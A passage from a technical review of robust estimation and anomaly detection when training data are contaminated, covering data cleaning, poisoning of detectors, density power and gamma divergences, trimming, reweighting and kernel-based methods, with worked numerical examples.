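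A perfectly trained network would therefore give the centre of the outlier cluster the same anomaly score as the centre of the clean data. A clean value of 3 would score 1.5 and look more anomalous than either centre. Unlike the log loss, the data score does not reflect how rare the outliers are.

Livernoche and colleagues tested their method, K-DSM, on the 57 ADBench datasets. Their main measure was AUC-PR, which is high when the points with the highest anomaly scores are mostly real anomalies. Random guessing gives an AUC-PR about equal to the share of anomalies in the test data. K-DSM averaged 0.627 after training on clean data, the best of 14 methods, but only 0.188 after training on contaminated data. Part of the drop may be due to a difference in the test sets, because the clean experiments used half of the normal points for training and left them out of the test set, which raises AUC-PR.

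One method reduces the damage by keeping a second copy of the network, called a teacher. At each step, the teacher's weights become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the current network's. The teacher scores each batch, and training skips the 20% of points with the highest scores. Because the teacher changes slowly, it avoids a feedback loop in which skipping a point makes the network fit it worse, which makes the point more likely to be skipped again.

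The filter raised K-DSM's AUC-PR on contaminated data from 0.188 to 0.343, the best of the 14. The minimum covariance determinant, a much older method that fits a Gaussian to the most concentrated part of the data, came close with an AUC-PR of 0.321. It also had the highest ordinary AUC, 0.730 compared with 0.701 for the filtered K-DSM. But the filter lowered AUC-PR from 0.177 to 0.169 for a network that learns the data score at several noise levels.

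Skipping a fixed 20% of points is a weakness. If contamination is 5%, at least three-quarters of those skipped are clean on average, and if it is above 20%, some contaminants always remain. Livernoche and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods such as nearest-neighbour distance hold up better when contamination is very low.

### Cleaning the data before training

Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, remove suspect points before training the detector. An autoencoder that trains for long enough learns to reconstruct anomalies too, so they look at how it behaves early on:

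1. Train a simple autoencoder for ten iterations, and after each one measure how similar every point is to its reconstruction.
2. For each point, calculate the standard deviation of the changes in similarity from one iteration to the next. Anomalies should have unusual values, because the autoencoder reconstructs them erratically.
3. Use an ordinary outlier detector to find the points with unusual values, and delete them.

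Any detector can then train on the remaining data, and the procedure doesn't require knowing the contamination fraction. Across 8 detectors and 10 datasets, cleaning raised accuracy by 7.3% on average and the F1 score by 11.2%. F1 combines the share of flagged points that are real anomalies with the share of anomalies the detector catches. The procedure kept at least 90% of the normal points.

LOF benefited most, with its F1 rising from 0.33 to 0.80 on one set of network-traffic records. The autoencoder detector's F1 stayed the same to two decimal places on five of the ten datasets. On one of those five it was already 0.93 with contaminated data, so contamination can't have done much harm there. But the size of the gains is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For LOF on heart recordings, one table implies a gain of 0.54 and another gives 0.21.

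Cleaning became unreliable when contamination exceeded about 23%, presumably because anomalies that common no longer look unusual. It also deleted points from uncontaminated datasets, a form of swamping. Masakuna and colleagues assume that anomalies in training data are harmful noise, though they accept that some rare points may be informative.

Another option is to relabel suspected anomalies instead of deleting them. *IMPACT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses influence functions to estimate how each training sample affects a time-series detector's loss on a validation set. If a supposedly normal sample raises that loss, the system relabels it as an anomaly and retrains the detector, which then learns from it. With 2% contamination, the system had the highest AUC on all eight datasets, but it also generates artificial anomalies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of relabelling.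 It also needs some labelled anomalies and a trustworthy validation set, which many users don't have.

### When someone contaminates the data on purpose

Anyone who can add training data can widen what a detector treats as normal until it includes the behaviour they want to hide. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed this threat for a detector that flags anything further than a fixed radius from the mean of its training data. The detector keeps learning from new traffic, so an attacker can gradually shift the mean by adding points that the detector accepts as normal.

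The number of points needed to shift the mean depends on the detector's memory. If the detector gives the newest point a weight of 1/n, each accepted point can move the mean by at most 1/n of the radius. With n = 1,000, moving the mean by one radius takes 1,000 points, and moving it by five takes 5,000. If the detector instead averages all the points it has accepted, each new point counts for less than the one before. Starting from 1,000 points, a shift of one radius then takes about 1,700 more, and a shift of five takes about 147,000. But such a detector is also slow to adapt when normal behaviour really changes.

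Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic is more effective. If a fraction ν comes from the attacker and the detector accepts all legitimate traffic, the legitimate points pull the mean back towards its original position, and the average shift levels off at ν/(1 − ν) radii. That is 0.11 radii at a share of 10% and one radius at 50%. Kloft and Laskov's experiments with real web traffic and real attacks agreed closely with their theoretical bounds.

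Many detectors learn from stored records, and an attacker or someone exporting data carelessly may put bad records directly into the archive. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, using data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. They trained 11 detectors on normal operation, then trained them again with attack records mixed in as if they were normal.

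Adding attack records equal to 1% of the normal data cut LOF's F1 score from 0.876 to about 0.40 and a nearest-neighbour detector's from 0.848 to about 0.34. Four detectors that summarise the data more coarsely, including principal component analysis, lost at most 0.068, even at 10%. These four scored lower on clean data, between 0.73 and 0.81, so the detectors that were most accurate without contamination were generally not the most robust to it.

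The difference makes sense given how the detectors work. LOF used a sample of about 50,000 training records, of which roughly 500 would be attacks at the 1% level. It compares each new record with only its 20 nearest neighbours, so a new attack that resembles the planted ones can have enough similar neighbours to look normal, however many clean records there are elsewhere.

Two design choices affect how far these results apply. Ozbek and colleagues split most of the data at random, so records from the same attack, taken moments apart, could appear in both training and testing. This probably exaggerates the harm to neighbour-based detectors. They also reset every threshold using clean, labelled data, which removes the threshold shift that caused most of the harm in the Gaussian example. The stable detectors might do worse without this reset.

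Small random errors in normal records did little harm in the same study. The noise had a standard deviation only 0.15 times that of each feature, so even adding it to 10% of records would raise a feature's variance by about 0.2%.

Deliberate poisoning can also fail. Kravchik (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison autoencoder detectors that keep training while in use, and succeeded only for a few types and sizes of attack. A detector trained on SWaT data resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. Ozbek and colleagues put attack records amounting to 10% of the normal data directly into an autoencoder's training set, and its F1 fell from 0.867 to about 0.57. The models and measures differ, but the contrast suggests that an attacker who can write to stored training data has far more power than one who can only influence a detector's regular updates.

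## Divergences that discount improbable points

Cleaning the data means deciding which points are bad before fitting the final model. The density power divergence keeps every point but gives less weight to those where the model's density is low. The weights change as the model changes. For a data density p and a model density p_θ, the divergence is

d_α(p, p_θ) = ∫ p_θ^(1+α) dx − (1 + 1/α) ∫ p · p_θ^α dx + (1/α) ∫ p^(1+α) dx

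The analyst chooses a positive α. As α approaches zero, the divergence approaches the KL divergence, and at α = 1 it is the integral of the squared difference between the two densities.

The last integral doesn't contain θ, so it plays no part in the fit. The middle one is an average over the data, which the training points can estimate directly. Fitting therefore means minimising

∫ p_θ^(1+α) dx − (1 + 1/α) · (1/n) Σ p_θ(x_i)^α

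### A weighted score equation

The gradient of p_θ^α is α · p_θ^α · s, where s is the score function. Differentiating the expression above and setting the result to zero gives

(1/n) Σ p_θ(x_i)^α s(x_i; θ) = ∫ p_θ(x)^(1+α) s(x; θ) dx

When α = 0, every weight is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, which gives the maximum-likelihood score equation. When α is positive, each score is weighted by the model density raised to the power α. With α = 0.25 and the clean model N(0, 1) from the running example, the weights relative to a point at the centre are 0.61 for a clean point at 2, 0.32 for a clean point at 3, and about 2 × 10⁻²² for an outlier at 20.

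For the mean of N(0, 1), the influence function is (1 + α)^(3/2) · x · exp(−αx²/2). It peaks at x = 1/√α, which is 2 when α = 0.25, and then falls back towards zero, so it is redescending.

The integral on the right-hand side corrects for the weight that clean points in the tails lose. Without it, the fitted distribution would be too narrow. On clean Gaussian data with variance σ², the uncorrected equation gives a variance of (1 − α)σ², which is 0.75σ² at α = 0.25. The integral equals the left-hand side's expected value under the model, so if the model is correct, the true parameters solve the full equation and the estimate is consistent. If a Gaussian's width is fixed, the integral has no effect on its estimated centre, so the robust autoencoders described earlier could leave it out.

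With 1% contamination, the density power fit at α = 0.25 has a mean of nearly zero and a variance of 1.003, compared with 4.96 for maximum likelihood.

### The gamma-divergence

Futami and colleagues set out a close relative, the gamma-divergence, alongside the density power divergence. The part that depends on the model is

−(1/γ) log[(1/n) Σ p_θ(x_i)^γ] + (1/(1+γ)) log ∫ p_θ^(1+γ) dx

The logarithms change the estimating equation only by making the weights on the training points add up to one, and likewise the weights in the correction. An outlier with almost no weight therefore has almost no effect. In the density power equation, such an outlier still counts towards n, which makes the correction slightly too large for the remaining clean points.

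At 1% contamination, the choice between the density power and gamma fits hardly matters. At 30%, with α and γ both 0.25, the density power fit has a variance of 1.14 in the running example and the gamma fit has a variance of 1.00. If only the centre is unknown, the two methods give the same estimate, because the integral in each objective doesn't depend on the centre and taking a logarithm doesn't move the optimum.

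The gamma-divergence also stays the same when p_θ is multiplied by a constant, which makes it useful for models whose densities nobody can normalise.

### How small an alpha is enough

The fruit-fly counts and Newcomb's light measurements show that a small α can remove most of the distortion. The last row gives the maximum-likelihood fit without the outliers.

| α | Fruit-fly rate | Newcomb centre | Newcomb standard deviation |
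|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximum likelihood) | 3.06 | 26.21 | 10.66 |
| 0.01 | 0.447 | 26.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.392 | 27.60 | 5.39 |
| 0, outliers removed | 0.394 | 27.75 | 5.04 |

An α of 0.01 is nearly large enough for the fruit-fly data but has little effect on Newcomb's. A point with a log loss of L nats has a weight of exp(−αL), so the α needed depends on how improbable the outlier is under the fitted model. The male with 91 affected daughters has a loss of about 396 nats at the fitted rate, so his weight is 0.02. Newcomb's reading of −44 keeps 78% of the weight of a central reading, because the fitted Gaussian is still wide enough to make it only moderately improbable.

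At α = 0.1 the Gaussian narrows, and the relative weight of the −44 reading falls to about 0.0001. The −2 reading still has a relative weight of 0.22, which accounts for much of the remaining gap between 5.39 and 5.04.

### Breakdown and repeated values

For a normal model with unknown mean and standard deviation, Basu and colleagues (1998) give a breakdown bound of α/(1 + α)^(3/2) under the particular contamination they consider. The bound is 0.087 at α = 0.1, 0.179 at α = 0.25 and 0.354 at α = 1.

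The same threshold appears if many bad points share exactly the same value. Suppose the model centres itself on that value and its standard deviation σ shrinks towards zero. The density at every other point goes to zero, and so does that point's contribution to the fit. The objective is then proportional to

σ^(−α) · [(1 + α)^(−1/2) − (1 + 1/α) · (share of repeated points)]

If the share exceeds α/(1 + α)^(3/2), the bracket is negative and the objective falls without limit. Maximum likelihood can't collapse a single Gaussian in this way, because the points left outside would have infinite loss. The density power divergence keeps the loss on those points finite, even when they make up most of the dataset.

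Rounding can produce enough repeats. Seven of Newcomb's 66 readings (10.6%) are exactly 28, so at α = 0.1 the objective strictly has no minimum, and the fit in the table is only a local minimum. This is harmless in practice because the collapsed solution has a lower objective only when σ is below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and any sensible lower limit on σ rules that out. A larger group of identical values, such as a sensor's repeated error code, could be a real problem.

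### The price on clean data

Giving improbable points less weight discards some information when the data are clean. For the mean of a p-dimensional Gaussian with known covariance, the weights determine how much information is lost.

Take a standard Gaussian and let w = exp(−α‖x‖²/2) be the weight of a point x. The variance of a weighted estimate of one coordinate of the mean is proportional to E[w²x₁²]/(E[wx₁²])². The two averages are:

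- E[w²x₁²] = (1 + 2α)^(−(p/2 + 1))
- E[wx₁²] = (1 + α)^(−(p/2 + 1))

The variance is therefore larger than that of the sample mean by a factor of

((1 + α)²/(1 + 2α))^(p/2 + 1) = (1 + α²/(1 + 2α))^(p/2 + 1)

The relative efficiency is one divided by this factor. An efficiency of 0.5 means the method needs twice as much clean data as maximum likelihood to reach the same precision.

| Dimensions | Efficiency at α = 0.25 | Efficiency at α = 0.01 |
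|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.941 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.995 |
| 784 | 0.0000001 | 0.96 |

In one dimension, setting α = 0.25 reduces efficiency as much as discarding about 6% of the data. In 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit, the same setting leaves one ten-millionth of the efficiency.

The collapse happens because the weight depends on the whole vector. In 784 dimensions, the squared length of a clean point has a mean of 784 and a standard deviation of about 40. At α = 0.25, a point whose squared length is one standard deviation above the mean has about 1/140 the weight of a point at the mean. A few points that happen to lie near the centre then determine the estimate.

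Reducing α restores the efficiency but weakens the protection against some outliers. At α = 0.01, an image that is wrong at hundreds of pixels may still lose nearly all its weight, because its log loss may be hundreds of nats above normal. But an error of 20 standard deviations in a single coordinate adds only 200 nats, which leaves the point with 14% of its normal weight.

These figures apply to the mean of a Gaussian with independent coordinates. For neural models they are only a warning, because pixels in real images are strongly related and a network has many parameters besides a mean. The warning is consistent with the results for the robust autoencoder described earlier, which rejected normal digits at values above about 0.01.

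### Why KL is hard to replace

A scoring rule assigns a loss to a predicted distribution based on the observed outcome. The rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution minimizes the expected loss. The log loss and the density power loss are both strictly proper.

The log loss is also local, meaning it depends only on the density at the observed point. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) explains that the log loss is essentially the only proper rule with this property when there are more than two possible outcomes.

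Suppose the outcomes have true probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, …, and the loss is a smooth function ℓ of the predicted probability of whatever occurred. The best predictions q_i minimise Σ p_i ℓ(q_i) while adding up to one, which requires p_i ℓ′(q_i) to be the same for every outcome. If the loss is proper, the minimum is at q_i = p_i, so p · ℓ′(p) must have the same value at every probability p. The loss must therefore be a multiple of −log p, plus a constant. The argument fails with two outcomes because the probability of one determines the probability of the other.

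Any other strictly proper rule therefore needs information from somewhere besides the observed density. For the density power divergence, this is the correction integral. How hard it is to calculate depends on the model:

- For a classifier, the integral is a sum over the classes, and the network already calculates all of their probabilities. Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, use this to train image classifiers with a family of divergences that includes the density power divergence. They report better accuracy with wrong labels and competitive accuracy on clean data.
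- For a language model, the sum runs over the vocabulary at each token. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the Brier score and a wider "power" family for this purpose. The Brier score, a squared error between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, corresponds to the density power divergence at α = 1.
- For a network that predicts a number with Gaussian errors, the integral has a simple formula. Futami and colleagues proved that with ReLU activations, both the density power and gamma versions of their Bayesian training method have bounded influence for wrong outputs and for extreme inputs. The ordinary version has unbounded influence for both.
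- For a normalising flow, the integral runs over every possible image or recording. Alexanderson and Henter call such integrals intractable for the flows in common use, which is why they changed the base distribution instead of the divergence.

Diffusion models avoid the problem differently. Their training compares two Gaussians at each denoising step, so Li and Dong could replace the KL divergence at each step separately.

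Random sampling can approximate the integral when it has no formula. The integral's gradient is (1 + α) times the average of p_θ^α · s over the model's own distribution, so training can draw samples from the model and average them. *Minimizing robust density power-based divergences for general parametric density models* (2023) does this and shows that, after enough steps, the gradient of the divergence becomes close to zero. The conditions for this result hold for a mixture of Gaussians. The method is also possible in principle for a flow, which can generate samples and calculate their densities. But in high dimensions p_θ^α can vary enormously between samples, for the same reason that efficiency collapses, and a few samples may then dominate the average.

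Using derivatives is another way to avoid the integral. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes the Hyvärinen score, which depends on the first and second derivatives of the log density at the observed point. A constant multiplying the density disappears from these derivatives, so the model doesn't have to be normalised.

But avoiding the integral doesn't by itself give robustness. For a single Gaussian, minimising the Hyvärinen score gives the sample mean and variance, as maximum likelihood does. *Robust inference using density-powered Stein operators* (Eguchi, 2025) adds a weight equal to a power of the model density, which again doesn't require the normalising constant. In Eguchi's examples, positive powers can stabilise the fit under targeted contamination, but a power of zero is better when the data are clean and the model is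 correct.

The log loss has another advantage. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) shows that a smooth transformation of the data, such as taking logarithms, doesn't affect how the log loss compares two models. Such a transformation can reverse the models' ranking under the non-local rules that Du considers. Density power weights also depend on the choice of scale. If an analyst models the logarithm of blood sugar instead of blood sugar itself, the density at a reading x is multiplied by x, so the weight is multiplied by x^α. High readings then gain influence on the fit relative to low ones.

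### Energy-based models

An energy-based model uses a neural network to assign each point x an energy E(x). The model's density at x is exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z is the integral that makes the total probability one. Contrastive divergence, the standard training method, approximates maximum likelihood without calculating Z. At each step, it lowers the energy of some training points and raises the energy of samples from the model.

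Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Pseudo-Spherical Contrastive Divergence*, replaced the log loss with the model-dependent part of the gamma-divergence. Multiplying the density by a constant doesn't change this loss, so Z cancels. The training procedure has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of training points, and generate a batch of samples from the model by noisy gradient descent on the energy.
2. Give every point in both batches a weight proportional to exp(−γE(x)), scaled so that each batch's weights add up to one.
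3. Lower the weighted average energy of the training points and raise the weighted average energy of the samples.

When γ = 0, the weights are equal and the method is ordinary contrastive divergence. When γ is positive, training points with high energy, and therefore low density, have little effect. The method needs no second network, unlike the adversarial approach to robust divergences, and takes about as much computation as contrastive divergence.

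Yu and colleagues tested it on data from N(−1, 0.5) contaminated with a narrow cluster, N(2, 0.05). The table gives the KL divergence from the clean distribution to the fitted model, which is zero for a perfect fit.

| Contamination | Contrastive divergence | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0067 | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 |
| 10% | 0.198 | 0.0017 | 0.000002 | 0.0001 |
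| 20% | 0.387 | 0.186 | 0.000006 | 0.0002 |
| 30% | 0.544 | 0.543 | 0.312 | 0.0003 |

Contrastive divergence gives almost exactly the same errors as a single Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood. A γ of 0.5 works at 10% contamination but gives no benefit at 30%, where only γ = 2 recovers the clean distribution.

A larger γ isn't always safer. The loss also favours narrow clusters, because their densities are high. At 30% contamination, γ = 2 gives the clean cluster only a slightly lower loss than the contaminating one, and at γ = 3 the order reverses, so the best single Gaussian would fit the contaminating cluster.

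Yu and colleagues tested this on images by replacing 10% of the training set with random noise. A model trained with contrastive divergence gradually generated more noise, and then its training diverged, while the new method kept improving a small CIFAR-10 model. But they had pretrained the model, so it could already recognise unfamiliar images to some extent. They point out that a randomly initialised model couldn't be robust, because it would have no way to distinguish the contamination from the rest of the data.

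This limitation applies to every strictly proper scoring rule, because the contaminated distribution has the lowest expected loss whenever the model family can represent it. For example, a fully flexible language model trained with the Brier score would reproduce the errors in its data as often as one trained with the log loss. Discounting improbable points helps only when something else, such as a restricted model family or a good initialization, makes the bad points improbable under the model.

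Yu and colleagues also obtained better images without added contamination. On CIFAR-10, training with contrastive divergence gave an FID of 37.9 (lower is better), compared with 29.8 for γ = 1 and 28.0 for γ = −0.5. Robustness doesn't explain this improvement, because a negative γ gives improbable points more weight and a robust method gives them less.

Their theory also suggests that a large γ can require many samples. The number that guarantees an accurate gradient contains a factor of e^(8γK), where K is the largest absolute energy. With γ = 1 and energies between −2 and 2, this factor is about nine million. The guarantee covers the worst case, and training can work with far fewer samples.

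### The search for the best trade-off

The density power and gamma divergences are two members of a larger class, and Roy, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, looked for the best member. In the version that needs no density estimate, the analyst minimises

(1/(1+α)) ψ(∫ p_θ^(1+α) dx) − (1/α) ψ((1/n) Σ p_θ(x_i)^α)

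where ψ is an increasing function. Choosing ψ(x) = x gives the density power divergence, and ψ(x) = log x gives the gamma-divergence.

Suppose the analyst fixes α and requires a breakdown point of at least ε*. No single ψ has the lowest variance for every possible clean distribution, so Roy and colleagues minimise the variance in the worst case. Their theorem states that the best choice is a power, ψ(x) = x^φ, with

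φ = log(1 + 1/α) / (−log(1 − ε*))

This exponent doesn't depend on the model or on where the outliers are. It is exactly 1 for α = 1 and a breakdown point of one half, so the density power divergence is optimal in that case. It is about 5.6 for α = 0.25 and a breakdown point of one quarter.

The theorem requires the clean data to come from the model family and the outliers to be so far away that they no longer overlap with the clean data. It also requires an upper bound on ∫ p^(1+α), both for the contaminating density and for every density in the family. This bound excludes contamination in ever narrower spikes and a Gaussian whose width can shrink to zero, so the theorem doesn't cover the repeated-value example, where the fit collapses.

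The breakdown point is one half for every positive α if only the centre is unknown and the outliers have the same shape as the clean data. This doesn't contradict the 1998 bound of 0.087 at α = 0.1, because that bound applies when the standard deviation is also unknown. In a simulation with α = 0.5, the error in the centre stayed small compared with the distance to the outliers in every dimension tested. But a high breakdown point doesn't imply efficiency. At α = 0.5, the variance formula for a Gaussian mean with independent coordinates gives an efficiency of about 0.0025 in 100 dimensions.

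Roy and colleagues also estimated the scale of a gamma distribution with shape 2 and a true scale of 1. At α = 1, the density power divergence estimate broke down at 35% contamination and had a variance of 0.803. A power of 1.609 raised the breakdown point to 50% and, according to their formula, lowered the variance to 0.605.

The variances in this experiment can't all be right. The Fisher information is 2, so a well-behaved consistent estimator can't have a variance below 0.5, yet the results include 0.243 and 0.047. The formula used to calculate the variances leaves out the random variation in the derivative of ψ, which depends on the sample average of p_θ(x_i)^α. The variances calculated from the paper's influence function, which includes this variation, are 0.75 instead of 0.605 and 0.69 instead of 0.047.

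In this example, the power of 1.609 still gives a lower variance than the density power divergence, but by about 6% instead of 25%. The optimality proof uses the same variance formula, so it doesn't show that the recommended power has the lowest actual variance. The breakdown results don't depend on that formula.

The theorem also doesn't determine α, so the analyst has to choose it. Basak, Basu and Jones (2021), in *On the 'optimal' density power divergence tuning parameter*, call this choice a major challenge, because a larger α always reduces efficiency and the analyst doesn't know how contaminated the data are. Earlier methods for choosing α used a preliminary robust fit, and the result could depend on which fit the analyst used. Basak and colleagues refined one of these methods to remove that dependence.

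## Trimming, reweighting and the problem of rare valid data

Density-power weighting changes the loss so that improbable points count for less. Other methods keep the log loss but change which training points enter the average or how much each one counts.

### Trimmed likelihood

Trimmed likelihood fits a model to the training points it can explain best. The analyst chooses a fraction to drop, and the algorithm alternates between two steps:

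1. Fit the model by maximum likelihood to the points currently kept.
2. Compute every point's loss under the new fit, and keep all but the chosen fraction with the highest losses.

Neither step can raise the average loss on the kept points, so the procedure settles down, though possibly at a poor local solution.

In the running example, the first fit, N(0.2, 4.96), is much too wide, but the outliers around 20 still have the highest losses. Dropping the 1% of points with the highest losses therefore removes nearly all the outliers, and the next fit is close to N(0, 1). Trimming uses only the ranking of the losses, so it also works despite masking. At 10% contamination, the three-standard-deviation rule misses most of the outliers, but dropping the 10% of points with the highest losses still removes them.

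The result depends on the fraction dropped, however. Dropping 0.5% in the running example leaves half the outliers, and the variance is about 2.8. Dropping 5% also removes the tails of the clean data, and the variance falls to 0.79. Plain trimming has no correction term for this kind of shrinkage, unlike the density power divergence.

*Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (2026) tests trimming on a logistic regression classifier trained on 2,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones. Flipping 1% of the training labels reduced test accuracy from 99.1% to 89.3%. Trimming 5% of the training data raised it to 98.4%, and all the mislabelled images received zero weight. Only 20 labels were wrong, so the trimming also discarded the equivalent of about 80 correctly labelled images, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

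A softer version of trimming lets the model estimate how likely each example is to be corrupted. *Neural Bayesian Anomaly Mitigation* (2026) does this for supervised networks by adding a second distribution for corrupted outputs and a network that predicts the probability of corruption for each input. In a test where the researchers knew which examples were corrupted, the method separated them from clean ones with 96.7% accuracy.

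### Trimming a normalising flow

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection by Robust Density Estimation* (Liu, Tan and Zhou, 2022) applied trimming to Real NVP, a normalising flow. In each training batch, the method drops the points with the lowest density and averages the gradients of the rest. The fraction dropped is an estimate of the contamination fraction ε.

Liu and colleagues start from the gradient of the log loss, −∇p_θ(x)/p_θ(x). If the density changes at a rate of at most L as the parameters move, this gradient has length at most L/p_θ(x), so the bound is highest where the density is lowest. The bound can be extremely loose. For the mean of N(0, 1), the gradient at x = 20 has length 20, while 1/p_θ(x) is about 10⁸⁷. But after trimming, any remaining outlier fits about as well as some clean point, which limits its gradient. They conclude that the error in the average gradient is at most proportional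 to ε and L.

L also has to be small, so they added spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the output of each layer in the flow's internal networks can change with its input. They tested the method on two-dimensional data shaped like a pair of crescents, with 5% contamination. Trimming alone worked when the outliers were scattered evenly, but a tight cluster of outliers still distorted the density. Trimming with spectral normalisation handled both cases, probably because a smoother flow can't easily form a separate peak on a small cluster.

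They then trained on 16 standard anomaly-detection datasets without removing the anomalies. The table gives the AUC for four of these datasets and the average over all 16. Isolation forest, an older method, looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest.

| Dataset | Ordinary flow | Trimmed and smoothed flow | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| musk | 0.794 | 0.991 | 0.997 |
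| shuttle | 0.825 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| letter | 0.915 | 0.930 | 0.621 |
| pendigits | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.943 |
| Average of 16 | 0.816 | 0.854 | 0.841 |

The new method beat the ordinary flow on 13 datasets, but two of them, musk and shuttle, account for about 60% of the average gain. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 10% contamination, the average AUC rose by only about 0.01, whether the anomalies came from many categories or just one. Removing spectral normalisation made the results worse on 8 of the 16 datasets and made no difference on at least 4 others.

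Liu and colleagues also varied the assumed contamination from 5% to 20% when the true figure was 10%, and the AUC stayed fairly stable. This is reassuring if you only need a ranking, but AUC wouldn't show whether the fitted density had become too narrow.

Trimming within batches can also leave outliers behind. At 10% contamination, a random batch of 100 points contains more than ten outliers about 42% of the time, and dropping ten points then can't remove them all.

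### Errors that the model already fits

Trimming can only remove errors that have a high loss. Suppose 10% of the data form a narrow cluster at 20, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a flexible model has learned the contaminated density. The loss is 0.92 nats at the centre of this cluster and 1.02 at the centre of the clean data. Dropping the worst 10% of all points would remove about 10% of the clean points and 9% of the outliers, so the contamination fraction would hardly change.

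A repeated error code from a sensor could produce a cluster of outliers. Trimming is more useful if it starts before the model has learned these errors, but the model must already fit the clean data well enough that the clean examples have lower losses than the errors.

Trimming can also miss errors that lie among the clean data. If someone accidentally copies a reading of 0.5 a thousand times, every copy is close to the centre of N(0, 1), so trimming will keep them all.

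### Optimistically weighted likelihood

Dewaskar, Tosh and colleagues (2023), in *Robustifying Likelihoods by Optimistically Re-weighting Data*, use a criterion that can detect such copies. They look for a distribution Q that is close to the data and as favourable as possible to the model:

min over θ, min over Q with TV(Q, p) ≤ r, of KL(Q ‖ p_θ)

Here TV is the total variation distance, and the analyst chooses the radius r. At r = 0, Q must equal the data distribution, and the method is maximum likelihood. At r = 0.05, the method can form Q by moving up to 5% of the data distribution's probability from some points to others.

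The algorithm alternates between finding the best weights for the current model and fitting the model to the weighted data. Finding the weights for a fixed model is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one, but optimizing the weights and model together can have local minima that aren't global.

Unlike trimming, this objective compares the density of the data with that of the model at each point. It can therefore reduce the weight of the thousand copied readings, because the data are much denser at 0.5 than any reasonable Gaussian predicts. It can also increase the weight of points where the data are sparser than the model predicts. The comparison requires an estimate of the data density, which is very hard to obtain in high dimensions.

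Dewaskar and colleagues illustrate the method with 1,000 points, most of them from two narrow Gaussians centred at −2.5 and 2.5. The other 5% are spread evenly between −1 and 1. These outliers between the two peaks distorted the maximum-likelihood fit much more than the reweighted fit with r = 0.05.

The minimum is zero for every model within distance r of the data, so the method may not have a unique answer. In the running example with the variance fixed at 1, only a mean of 0 reaches the minimum when r = 0.01. When r = 0.02, any mean within about 0.036 of 0 fits equally well. Dewaskar and colleagues accept this ambiguity because the differences are unimportant when r is small. They also prove that the method's breakdown point is at least r if r is less than half the best breakdown point that any consistent method can achieve for the model family.

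### Comparing samples through a kernel

Another approach avoids densities altogether. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of samples using a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/(2h²)), which is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones. If X and X′ are independent draws from one distribution, and Y and Y′ from the other, then

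MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions is large when points are more similar to others from their own distribution than to points from the other one. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the distributions are the same. Minimising the MMD between a generator's samples and the data can train the generator without computing a likelihood.

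Because the kernel never exceeds 1, MMD² between the contaminated data and the clean model is at most 2ε², where ε is the fraction of outliers. At 1% contamination this limit is 0.0002 wherever the outliers are, whereas KL has no such limit.

When a model is fitted by minimising maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), very distant outliers affect the fit less than moderately distant ones. Suppose 20% of the data come from N(d, 1), the rest come from N(0, 1), and we fit the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, using a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 for MMD. At d = 2, maximum likelihood gives a mean of 0.4 and MMD gives 0.27. At d = 5, the maximum-likelihood mean rises to 1, while the MMD mean falls to 0.02. The kernel value for points 5 apart is so close to zero that shifting the model slightly towards the outliers hardly increases its similarity to them.

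In *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026) compared KL and MMD in a related task. They trained a neural network on simulated datasets to infer a simulator's parameters from a short summary of the data, such as an average. Outliers in a real dataset can distort its summary and make the network's estimates inaccurate. To prevent this, they replaced the original summary with the one whose predicted data best matched the observations, measured by either KL or MMD.

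In one experiment, each dataset had 100 two-dimensional points from a Gaussian with an unknown mean. Each point had a 20% chance of being replaced by an outlier up to 5 units from zero in each coordinate. The KL version performed about as badly as the original network, while the MMD version was much more accurate. The MMD version's error fell as the outliers moved further out.

Khoo and colleagues attribute this fall to the bounded kernel, but part of it may come from a preliminary test. Their full method changes the summary only if this test detects a mismatch, and the test often missed smaller shifts. They use these misses to explain a sudden drop in error in another measure from the same task. Elsewhere, MMD became less accurate under severe contamination, and its advantage shrank as the number of dimensions increased from 2 to 100.

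### One dataset with two explanations

All these methods need some basis for treating a point as unwanted. A high loss may come from a corrupted record, a rare valid case, or something the model hasn't learned yet. Nearly everything has a high loss early in training, so loss truncation for text begins with a period of ordinary training.

Even a perfectly trained model doesn't resolve the ambiguity between errors and rare cases. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 standardised blood-sugar readings, with 9,900 around 0 and 100 around 20. Two explanations are possible:

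- All patients follow N(0, 1), and 1% of the readings are errors that follow N(20, 1).
- All the readings are correct, but 1% of the patients belong to a group in crisis whose readings follow N(20, 1).

Both explanations imply the same data distribution, 0.99·N(0, 1) + 0.01·N(20, 1), so any dataset is as probable under one as under the other. An analyst who thinks the two explanations are equally likely before seeing any readings should still think so after a million.

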